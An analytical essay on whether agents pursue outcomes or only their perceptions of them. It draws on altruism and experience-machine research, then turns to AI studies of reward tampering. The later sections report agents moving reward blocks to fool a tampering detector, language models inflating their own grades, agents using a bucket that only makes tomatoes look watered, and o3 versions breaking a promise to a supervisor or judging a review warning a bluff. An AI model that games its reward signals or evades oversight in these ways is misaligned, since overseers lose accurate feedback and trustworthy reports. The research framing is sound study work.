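In 1981, Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 women, all psychology students at the University of Kansas, watch what they believed was a live closed-circuit broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. They were actually watching a recording of an actor. After the second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

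The experimenters told some of the women that they could go home if they refused, and told the others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also varied how much empathy the women were likely to feel, by which Batson means sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone else, as opposed to being upset oneself. Before the broadcast, each woman read a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Its answers were either very like her own or very unlike them. There were eleven women in each of the four groups, and these percentages agreed to take the shocks:

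| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Anyone who only wanted to stop seeing Elaine suffer could do so by leaving. Many of the low-empathy women (top row) seem to have wanted this, since far more of them helped when refusing meant having to watch. Easy escape made no such difference among the high-empathy women (bottom row). Ten of the eleven who could have gone home took the shocks instead.

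With groups this small, one woman's decision changes a percentage by nine points, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of easy escape on the high-empathy women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Batson's team ran six experiments on escape, using two kinds of victim and two ways of making it easy to leave. The pattern usually held, but not when the experimenters warned participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported a good deal of empathy then tended to help only if it was hard to leave. Batson argues that they still wanted to help but wanted even more to avoid the pain. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since any failure to help can be explained by a stronger competing desire.

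A larger problem is that a woman who goes home will no longer see Elaine but will still know that Elaine is getting shocks, and this may bother her all evening. If she takes Elaine's place, she can believe that Elaine is safe. So a woman who valued only her own future beliefs might volunteer too.

Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, varied how easily participants thought they could stop thinking about the person in need. Participants who felt empathy helped more, even when they expected to stop thinking about the person fairly easily. Their choice resembles the one between the two pills but is easier, because participants who helped could expect to believe that they had helped, whereas anyone who takes Pill A will believe that the friend died.

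The link between empathy and helping, first found in small studies, has held up in a larger one. McAuliffe and colleagues tested it in 2018 in a preregistered online study of 680 people and called the results "unambiguously supportive". The results confirm that people who feel empathy help more, but they don't confirm the finding about escape.

Many later experiments try to vary empathy by telling some participants to imagine how the victim feels and others to stay objective. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020) combined the results of such experiments in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* Telling people to stay objective reduced their empathy compared with giving them no instructions, but telling them to imagine the victim's feelings didn't significantly increase it. So people in the "high empathy" group probably react much as they would have without instructions, and the two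 groups differ mainly because the other group's empathy was reduced.

Jim Fultz, Batson and others (1986) used instructions of this kind to test whether empathic people help only because they are afraid of looking bad. They offered participants the chance to spend time with Janet Arnold, supposedly a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. In one condition, participants handled everything in sealed envelopes and believed that neither Janet nor the professor would ever know if they refused. Those who had imagined Janet's feelings still offered her more time than those who had stayed objective.

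The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an envelope can't hide a refusal from an all-knowing God, so people who expect divine punishment for ignoring Janet would behave just like altruists. It also lists motives that are neither selfish nor altruistic, such as an ultimate desire to follow a norm of one's culture. Batson has to rule out both before he can conclude that people are altruistic. Only fear of divine punishment could support the argument about percepts, and only if people fear the experience of being punished. A woman who helps Janet because she wants to follow her culture's norms wants something to be true of her conduct, beyond what she will see or feel. Helping out of habit isn't evidence either way, because it may have no goal.

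Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) argued instead that people help because they feel at one with the person they help. Participants chose which of several pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best represented the relationship, and rated how far they would use "we" for themselves and the other person. In these data, the sense of oneness predicted helping, but empathy had no effect of its own. Batson's team found faults in the method, ran two experiments without them, and found that empathy did play a role. Someone can also choose overlapping circles without believing that they are the other person. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the same person at 70. Nobody in these studies seems to have thought that they and the victim were one person in that sense.

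### Helping without hearing the result

If people help in order to enjoy the other person's relief, they should be less willing to help when they know they will never hear about it. Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland tested this in 1989. Participants watched an interview with a student who was struggling at university, and they could offer her advice. Some expected to learn later how she was getting on, and others expected to hear nothing more. Those who felt the most empathy helped more when they expected news. Smith and colleagues concluded that empathy makes people more sensitive to the joy they will share if the person in need recovers, and that they help in order to feel that joy.

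Batson and colleagues replied two years later with three experiments, in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis*. In the first, some people again expected to hear whether the woman had improved, and others didn't. In the other two, participants heard that the person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improvement, then chose whether to get an update.

Someone seeking shared joy should want news only when it is likely to be good. Suppose good news is worth 1, bad news is worth −1, and hearing nothing is worth 0. With a 20% chance of good news, an update is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the person should decline it. At 50% it is worth 0, and at 80% it is worth 0.6. If empathic people are seeking shared joy, their interest in the news should rise steeply with the odds. Batson's team didn't find this pattern in either experiment, and the results of the first didn't fit the hypothesis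 about joy either.

Smith's team thinks that empathic people lose most of their motivation when they will not learn the outcome, while Batson's team thinks that they keep it. Smith's team got its clearest result by sorting participants by the feelings they reported, whereas Batson's team tried to vary empathy experimentally. Batson's method is better for finding out what empathy causes, because people who report more empathy may differ from others in many ways, including how curious they are about other people. However, a few small experiments from one laboratory, all by the team whose hypothesis they support, are not enough to settle the question.

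Neither result would settle whether people value only their perceptions. If people help less when there will be no news, they may want the news as well as the recovery, or they may think advice does more good when someone will follow it up. If they help just as much, their goal may still be to believe that their advice worked, since they can imagine that without any news.

### Giving when someone else gives

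According to Batson and Shaw, someone who wants a victim's need met should be just as happy for another person to meet it, while someone who wants the pleasure of having helped has to be the one who helps. Economists call this pleasure "warm glow" and test for it by checking how people's donations change when others give more.

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, paired each of 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. Each student received $40 or $46 and could spend any part of it on books, which the Red Cross would give to the child. A foundation also contributed a fixed amount. Nobody else was buying books for the child, so the students knew exactly how much would be spent. Each student made six such decisions anonymously, and the experimenters carried out one, chosen at random.

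Two hypothetical donors illustrate what to look for. Olive cares only about how much is spent on the child and how much money she has left, and she wants 60% of her and the foundation's combined money to go on books. Walter cares only about how much he gives and how much he has left, and he always gives half of his own money.

| Foundation gives | Donor has | Olive gives | Walter gives |
|---|---|---|---|
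| $4 | $46 | $26 | $23 |
| $10 | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| $4 | $40 | $22.40 | $20 |

In the second row, the donor has $6 less than in the first and the foundation gives $6 more, as if the government had taxed the donor to pay for the foundation's larger gift. Olive still wants the child to have $30 worth of books, so she gives $6 less. Walter gives $3 less, and only because he is poorer. The foundation also gives $6 more in the second row than in the third, but the donor has the same amount of money in both. Olive gives $2.40 less in the second row than in the third because the child already has more books. Walter gives the same amount in both because the foundation's money doesn't add to his warm glow.

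Economists call the fall in donations "crowd-out". When the extra money is taken from the donor, crowd-out is 100% for anyone like Olive, however generous. For people like Walter, it depends on how generous they are. Walter's is 50%, but a donor who gave away 80% of his money for the warm glow alone would have a crowd-out of 80%, which is close to Olive's. Earlier laboratory studies had estimated crowd-out at anywhere from zero to 100%, and most concluded that donors had both motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues point out that a single figure below 100% can't show this, because warm glow alone could produce it.

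They solved this by measuring crowd-out twice, once when the foundation gave little and once when it gave a lot. One more book means less to a child who already has many, but giving $20 feels just as good to the donor. A donor with both motives should therefore behave more like Walter as the foundation gives more, and crowd-out should fall.

When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 at the students' expense, they gave 97 cents less for every dollar, which is not significantly different from a full dollar. When it rose from $28 to $34, they gave 82 cents less, which is significantly less than a dollar. The evidence that the figure fell from the low level to the high level is weaker (p = 0.07). When the foundation gave more and the students had the same amount of money, they gave 64 cents less per dollar at the low level and about 42 cents less at the high level. Both of these last figures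 would have been zero if all the students had been like Walter.

To estimate how much each motive mattered, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues used the utility function

(1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

where x is the money the student keeps, G is the total spent on books and g is the student's own gift. For the students as a group, α came out at 0.594 and β at 0.021, so warm glow made up about 3% of the weight on giving. Individual estimates were possible for 78 students. Of these, 37 cared only about the total, 8 cared only about their own gift, and 33 cared about both.

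Each individual estimate is based on six decisions and assumes that this formula is right. The formula doesn't fit perfectly, since with these values of α and β a student with an extra dollar should spend about 60 cents on the child, but the measured figure was about 40 cents. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also warn that people who give to their old university may have quite different motives from people who buy books for a child after a fire.

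Even so, the experiment counts against the suggestion that generous people give only to think well of themselves. If that were all they wanted, the foundation's gift should have made no difference to them. But the experiment can't separate a desire for the child to have books from a desire to believe that the child has them, because the students relied on what the experimenters told them about the total. A donor who wanted only the pleasant thought of a child with plenty of books, whoever had paid for them, would give exactly what Olive gives.

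### Turning the experience machine round

Surveys about Nozick's experience machine come closer to separating outcomes from the perception of them, because a person in the machine believes that things have happened when they haven't. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to caring about reality.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine scenario. He asked students to imagine learning that, because of a mix-up, their whole life so far had been a computer program, and that they could now be unplugged. He gave three versions to groups of 24 students. In the group told that they were really in a maximum security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. In the group told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% chose to stay. In the group told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay.

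If the usual refusal came from a strong desire to live in reality, far more people should have left. De Brigard suggests that people mostly want to keep the life they have, a tendency known as status quo bias. This weakens Nozick's evidence, but it doesn't show that people care only about their experiences. Half of the second group turned down what would probably have been a very pleasant life in Monaco, which counts against the view that people always choose the better experiences. The students who left without knowing what awaited them may have wanted the truth, or they may have been curious or hoped for something better.

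Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving De Brigard's machine means losing everyone you know and starting again. His experiments, which weren't limited to students, suggest that this makes status quo bias look stronger than it is. If so, some participants chose to stay because they were attached to particular people. It is hard to say how much that attachment counts as evidence, since the scenario also tells participants that those people were part of a program.

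In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers agreed with De Brigard that status quo bias best explains why people refuse to plug in. In his survey, 84% turned down Nozick's original machine. Removing distracting details from the story raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points, and having people choose for a stranger raised it by another 12. Support rose a further 12 points, to just over 50%, when the stranger had already spent half of his life in a machine, so that neither option was the status quo.

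The last change is the only one aimed directly at status quo bias, and it accounts for only 12 of the 40 points, although choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias. Choosing for a stranger also changes the question, because we are likely to think about what would be good for him, and someone can believe that a pleasant illusion is good for a stranger without wanting one for themselves. Even so, nearly half of the participants chose reality for the stranger.

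In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29% of people would enter the experience machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them the same sort of pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that made them function better in general. Dislike of tanks and electrodes therefore explains a good part of the usual reluctance to enter the machine, but it can't explain the 36-point difference between the two pills. People seem to prefer a pill that improves what they can do to one that only improves how things feel, though they may also expect better functioning to make them happier in the long run.

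Professional philosophers are less willing to enter the machine than any of these groups. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, 13% said they would and 77% said they wouldn't. They may have thought about the question more carefully, or they may have learned the expected answer as students.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends the explanation based on bias, and adds risk aversion and the example of virtual worlds such as Second Life, whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. Second Life is a weaker example than it seems, because the landscape is simulated but the other users are real people. A user who discovered that her closest friend there had been a script all along might well feel that she had lost something, even if every conversation had been just as she remembered it.

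All these surveys record what people say about an imaginary choice, and respondents may not accept all of the story's premises. The surveys also compare lives that would feel different. A choice between the experience machine and the result machine would be a more direct test, because life would feel the same in either.

### Choosing not to know

People sometimes avoid finding out how things are, which is the best evidence that they value the perception of outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) gave people a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. When participants knew that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 and taking $5 would leave that person with $5, 74% took the $5. In another condition, participants didn't know whether taking the $6 would hurt or help the other person. They could find out for free by clicking a button,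 but 44% didn't click it.

These participants could take the extra dollar without learning whether they had harmed anyone. The robot that hangs up a photograph and erases its memory does something similar. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 22 papers on choices of this kind, with more than 6,500 participants, and found that about 40% chose not to learn how their actions would affect others. People also behaved less generously when they could remain ignorant.

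If everyone cared only about the other player's payoff, they would all click the button, since it is free and would help them choose. Some of those who didn't click presumably cared about feeling decent or having an excuse. But most people did click, and even those who didn't may have cared somewhat about the other player, just not enough to look for a reason to give up a dollar.

A more serious case is Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it, and a genetic test can show years before any symptoms whether they will. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) found that few people at risk take the test. Those who don't take it tend to be optimistic about their health, and they make decisions about things like retirement as if they didn't have the disease, while people who know they have it decide quite differently.

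Some people seem willing to accept worse plans for the sake of a more comfortable belief. But they aren't accepting worse health, because the disease had no cure and a test result couldn't have changed whether they had it. A person who refuses the test may want very much to be healthy and also want to enjoy the years before finding out. To show that they care only about the belief, we would need to see them turn down a cure to avoid learning that they were ill.

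### Why a small concern for outcomes is enough

Most people probably care about both outcomes and experiences. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.9 to how good her future experiences will be and 0.1 to whether her friend lives, with each scored from 0 to 1. Pill A saves her friend and gives her experiences worth 0.5, while Pill B doesn't save him but gives her experiences worth 0.8. She takes Pill B, because it scores 0.72 and Pill A scores 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55.

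She still cares about more than her experiences. If she were offered another pill that saved the friend, still left her believing that he had died, and gave her experiences worth 0.7, it would score 0.63 + 0.1 = 0.73. She would choose it over Pill B, accepting slightly worse experiences for a recovery she would never hear about. Her goal is therefore not percept-based, even though nine tenths of the weight is on her percepts.

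The claim that agents can value only their percepts is much harder to establish than its denial, because it requires that everyone always give outcomes exactly zero weight. It gains little support from the low-empathy women who left rather than help Elaine, the eight students who gave only for the warm glow, or the people who didn't click the button, since its opponents agree that people often care about their own feelings. Empathic people's refusal to take painful shocks for a stranger puts an upper limit on how much they care about the stranger, but that limit may be well above zero.

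The best reply for a defender of the view that people value only their perceptions is that whenever participants in these experiments seemed to care about an outcome, they cared only about believing it was real. That reply fits the students who bought books and most of the people who helped Elaine. It is less convincing for the participants in the experiments by Stocks and colleagues, who expected to be able to put the victim out of their minds and helped anyway. They would have to have helped to gain a comforting belief that they could have done without.

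## Artificial agents whose signals can come apart from the world

AI researchers have also studied what happens when an agent can get the signal of success without succeeding, first in theory and later in simulated worlds and with language models.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine an agent closely modelled on AIXI that has a delusion box, a device that lets it rewrite its own percepts. Along with each action, the agent sends the box a program, which processes the world's output before the agent receives it. The program initially changes nothing, but the agent can replace it at any time. With a delusion box, the plant robot wouldn't need a photograph, because it could send a program that turns every picture green.

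Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box. All four choose actions by the same kind of calculation but have different utility functions.

| Agent | What it scores | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in each percept | Yes, to set the number to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Whether its observations fit a fixed description, the sooner the better | Yes, if faking them is quicker |
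| Prediction-seeking | Whether it predicted its next percept | Yes, to make its percepts easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds its history has ruled out | Not consistently, because it learns nothing from percepts it wrote itself |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward per step, between 0 and 1, that the agent expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 at every step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so trying is worth at least P. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so this is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent is therefore sure to use the box once

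P > Pr + (1 − P), or equivalently P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds, if r is 0.5, and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, if r is 0.9. It is higher in the second case because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain.

The agent may well start earlier, since the calculation assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about leaving it alone. Suppose instead that the agent would also get r in a world without a box, and that trying the box there wouldn't reduce this reward. Trying is then worth P + (1 − P)r, which is more than r for any P above zero, so the agent should try the box however unlikely it is to exist.

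The goal-seeking agent can choose the box even when P is very small, because its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose that three green pictures in a row would meet its goal, and that getting them honestly would take ten steps. Faking them is worth at least P/8 and getting them honestly is worth 1/1024, so the agent will use the box if P is above 1/128.

None of this shows that an intelligent agent must delude itself. Ring and Orseau stipulate that the goal-seeking agent's utility is "based on the observations only", and they define the reward-seeking agent's utility as the reward number it receives. They remark that every agent except the knowledge-seeking one is "not inherently interested in the environment", but this is true because they gave those agents utility functions that ignore the environment. Using the delusion box to argue that all goals are about percepts therefore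 assumes the conclusion.

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility function also takes only the interaction history as input, but this agent has a reason to keep its percepts genuine, because it can use them to rule out possible worlds only if they come from the world.

Ring and Orseau also show that an agent with a percept-based goal may take great interest in the world. In the second half of their paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can then get the maximum reward forever, as long as nothing interferes with its code. In the simple case they analyse, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. A robot that wanted only green pictures might therefore neglect its plant and guard its power supply.

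### Utility computed on a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) replied to Ring and Orseau with a different design. The agent first uses its actions and observations to infer a model of the environment, including parts that it can't observe. It then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight in the kitchen as he writes. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his model of the dogs, built from earlier observations.

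One of his worked examples has three on/off variables, which we can picture as switches inside a sealed machine. At each step, the middle switch takes the left switch's previous position, and the right switch takes the middle switch's previous position. The left switch turns on if exactly one of the other two was on and turns off otherwise, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite. Two lamps outside the machine show the positions of the left and right switches. The agent earns a point at each step if it correctly names the position of the middle switch, which no lamp shows. It can also make the lamps show whatever it likes, so it has a delusion box.

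Before it can earn points, the agent has to discover that there is a middle switch. Hibbard argues that it almost certainly will. If the agent leaves the lamps alone, they usually go through a cycle of seven steps, but two on/off variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps. If the agent takes over the lamps for a few steps and then lets go, the cycle usually resumes as if it had never stopped. Something other than the lamps must therefore store the position in the cycle, and the shortest model that fits the observations has three hidden variables. This counts against the semantic version of the argument, since an agent that receives only lamp signals ends up modeling something that isn't a lamp signal.

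The agent now has a reason to leave the lamps alone, whereas an agent that earned points for lit lamps would take them over and light them. As long as the agent can see the left lamp, it always knows the position of the middle switch, which has just copied the left one, so it earns a point at every step. If it takes over the lamps, it has to work out the switches' positions from its last genuine readings. Its first two guesses will each be right 99% of the time, but the occasional random reversals add up. By the seventieth guess it will be right about 72% of the time, and eventually it will do no better than tossing a coin.

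Hibbard's utility function still takes the history as its input, like the translated goals discussed earlier, but it uses the agent's actions as well as its observations. He therefore sees no contradiction with Ring and Orseau's results, which concern utility functions defined from observations alone.

He offers two examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents, and the switch example depends on chance. If the left switch never malfunctioned, an agent with an accurate model could predict the switches forever without looking, so it would neither lose nor gain by taking over the lamps. The agent that earns points for lit lamps gains from the takeover whether or not the switch malfunctions.

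A harder problem is that the designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. In the example, the agent has to find something in its model that fits the description "the environment variable that is not observed". It would fail if the model contained no hidden variable or several. Hibbard also mentions a goal about whether John Smith is healthy, which would require the agent to recognise both John Smith and his health. He assumes that algorithms for this kind of matching exist but doesn't discuss them in detail. An engineer who wrote "the plant in the blue pot is alive" might find that the robot's model contained both a plant and a picture of a plant, and that the robot had matched the description to the picture. This is a serious engineering problem, but it can arise only if the robot's model contains a plant as well as a picture.

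Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues later used causal diagrams to work out which designs give an agent an incentive to tamper. They distinguish changing the reward function from feeding it false information, called input tampering. The delusion box and the photograph are examples of input tampering. One remedy the researchers discuss is computing rewards from a model, as Hibbard proposed.

### Hidden rewards and movable rewards

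In the monitored Markov decision processes discussed earlier, a monitor reveals some rewards to the agent and hides others. In experiments, researchers score the agent on all its rewards, including the hidden ones, and on any penalties for using the monitor.

In one of Kazemipour and colleagues' tasks, the agent moves around a grid in search of a treasure chest worth 1. Gold bars are worth only 0.1, and a snake carries a penalty of 10. Certain squares also carry a penalty of 10, but the agent can never see it. A button switches the monitor on and off, and the agent loses 0.2 for every step with the monitor on. The best policy is to switch the monitor off if it is on, avoid the snake and the squares with the unseen penalty, and take the shortest path to the chest.

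Their algorithm learned this policy even when the monitor, while on, showed the reward only 5% of the time. An older algorithm kept returning to the squares with the invisible penalty because it never corrected its random initial guess about them. Across 48 benchmarks, the new algorithm did clearly better than the older one in 43 and about equally well in the other five. When the researchers gave the new algorithm a correct description of the monitor in advance, it needed about 30% fewer steps to find the best policy.

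Like the agent in the row of cells, the trained agent collects its reward without seeing it, relying on what it learned while the monitor was on.

A defender of the argument could reply that the agent wants to see itself standing at the chest, since it can always see where it is. These experiments can't rule that out. The monitor may hide a reward, but it never shows a false one, and the agent's view of the grid is always accurate, so nothing in the experiments is equivalent to hanging a photograph in front of the camera.

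Five years earlier, DeepMind had built a three-dimensional simulation with false rewards, described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The reward the agent receives is the distance, along one axis, between two blocks on the floor. The simulation moves one of the blocks to record each new reward, but the agent can also pick up the blocks and carry them.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents in this world. The agents' main task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then open a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent received ever differed from the correct number by more than 10.

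| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| The reward shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| The true reward, sent directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the top row mostly ignored the apples and moved the blocks. The detector had worked well on a similar agent that had never trained against it, but the agent that did learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

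The fourth row shows decoupled approval, the method that Uesato and colleagues recommend. At each step, the agent's policy picks two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks for a score on the other. If the action it carries out moves a block, the false score goes to the action it asked about. Because the two actions were picked independently, training has no systematic tendency to reinforce moving the blocks.

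The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every score, whichever action the agent asks about. In the experiments, a neural network trained on the true rewards produced the scores, more reliably than a person would.

The agents in the first and fourth rows both received their feedback through blocks they could move, but one learned to move the blocks and the other learned to collect apples. So an agent whose only feedback is a signal it can corrupt won't necessarily pursue the corrupted signal. What it learns to pursue also depends on how training uses the signal.

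The experiment doesn't show that the fourth agent valued apples. It may only have acquired good habits, and it had no incentive to protect the blocks. The agent that received the true reward directly also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working.

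Two recent experiments show how easily an observer could misread an agent's goal from its behaviour. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave agents a reward based on simulated needs and, in some runs, an action that reset those needs without solving the task. Agents with this shortcut solved a grid puzzle with a locked door in 2 of 80 training runs, while agents without it solved the puzzle in 71 of 80. In a second puzzle, the researchers expected agents with the shortcut to succeed in six of 20 runs, but they succeeded in none. Agents without the shortcut succeeded in all 20.

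The agents' behaviour doesn't show that they valued the signal above all else. According to the follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), solving the puzzle was the best policy even under the agents' own reward, so they would have received more of the signal by ignoring the shortcut. It seems more likely that they learned an easy habit and kept using it. The follow-up also used an automatic search to find a better reward function. When it then added a free reset that the search hadn't included, the agents' learning collapsed again.

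### Language models that can get the signal without the result

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews, doing simple arithmetic and summarising news articles. In the control condition, the reward was an outside measure of how good the answer was. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

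When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while their measured quality stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and by about 0.55 in the honest condition, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, which the models showed even when it brought no reward. For film reviews, the inflation in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

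Africa and Ting also prove that, under their assumptions, an agent's best policy is to give itself full marks. If the inflated grade always earns 1 and an honest attempt earns at most 0.7 on average, the agent loses at least 0.3 on average with each honest attempt. As with the delusion box, the proof assumes that the agent is trying to maximise the signal.

In the selfgrade condition, the reward did not depend on the quality of the summary, so training did not favor good summaries. The experiment shows what happens when developers train a model on a signal it controls, but not what a model that already valued good summaries would do if it could get high marks for bad ones.

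Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied larger models, including in a situation nearly the same as the plant robot's. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, they adapted a set of small grid worlds for language models. In one, the agent's task is to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered. They recorded both the observed reward, based on how the tomatoes looked, and a hidden reward, based on how many were really watered.

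| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The prompts contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions. The researchers didn't tell the models what the task was or how the rewards worked, so that the models wouldn't recognise a familiar safety test. A model that didn't know it was supposed to water tomatoes, or that the bucket changed only how they looked, could use the bucket without preferring appearances. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-5-mini wanted the tomatoes to look watered or that Qwen3-235B-Instruct wanted them to be watered.

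Another of these grid worlds shows that apparently good behaviour can be misleading too. A certain square may shut the agent down, and a well-behaved agent doesn't try to prevent this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward there, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the square for an object to collect. When the shutdown came, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

Programming gives models more realistic opportunities to get the signal without the result. Programmers check code with automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass them without doing what the user asked. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark in which the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass them all only by breaking a rule. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) plant shortcuts in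 ordinary computing tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. They also vary how much information about the shortcut they put in the prompt, to find out whether a warning about one shortcut prevents the use of others.

A model that cheats to pass a test may have concluded that passing was what the user wanted. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would short-circuit its own reward if it could. The commenter thinks o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain kinds of coding work, and that this probably doesn't carry over to other situations.

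### A test that separates the two goals

We can test whether an agent's goal is about a signal or about the state that normally causes it by breaking the link between them, letting the agent know, and seeing which one it pursues. For example, the engineer could fit the plant robot's watering can with a switch that changes the camera picture, then arrange two situations.

| What the robot correctly believes | If it wants a green picture | If it wants a living plant |
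|---|---|---|
| Watering keeps the plant alive but has no effect on the picture | Stops watering | Keeps watering |
| Watering turns the picture green but doesn't help the plant | Keeps watering | Stops watering |

The table assumes that watering takes a little effort, so the robot won't do it without a reason. As with the photograph, the test works only if the robot correctly predicts the effects of its actions, which the self-grading and tomato experiments didn't check.

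A language model can be told in its prompt what will earn a reward, and *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* did this with versions of o3 saved at different points in its training. The instructions ask for one kind of number, while a field in the prompt hints that a different kind will earn a reward. A version from late in reinforcement learning, before any safety training, followed the hint more often than an earlier version or the o3 that OpenAI released. The late version didn't follow the hint when the field was called something like "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply obeying whatever stood out in the prompt.

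The late version sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said this was misaligned and unwanted. When the prompt warned that humans would review its reasoning, the model sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. This makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that doesn't believe the prompt hasn't learned from it that the signal no longer matches the intended result. OpenAI considers such tests unreliable for this reason.

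Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the models' beliefs through training instead. They generated thousands of fictitious articles, memos and textbook passages about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. They trained one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models couldn't simply imitate a described behavior.

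Højmark and colleagues needed the conflict between the grader and the leadership because changing one of a model's beliefs tends to change others. In an early trial, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it inferred the leadership would want to follow the law. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader rewards might conclude that its users want the same thing.

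The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by using it. They did this with an early and a late version of o3, neither of which had received safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
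|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

In most cases, the late version did what it believed the grader rewarded, although it had also learned that the leadership wanted the opposite. In one example, which the researchers chose for its clarity, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader only runs the tests, and broke its promise.

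They got similar results with harmless coding style choices. One test compared how often a model built lists in a certain way when it believed that the grader preferred that way and someone else didn't, and how often it did so when it believed the reverse. The first rate was higher by 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and by 86 points for a copy that another organisation had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. The same kind of training raised the difference from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

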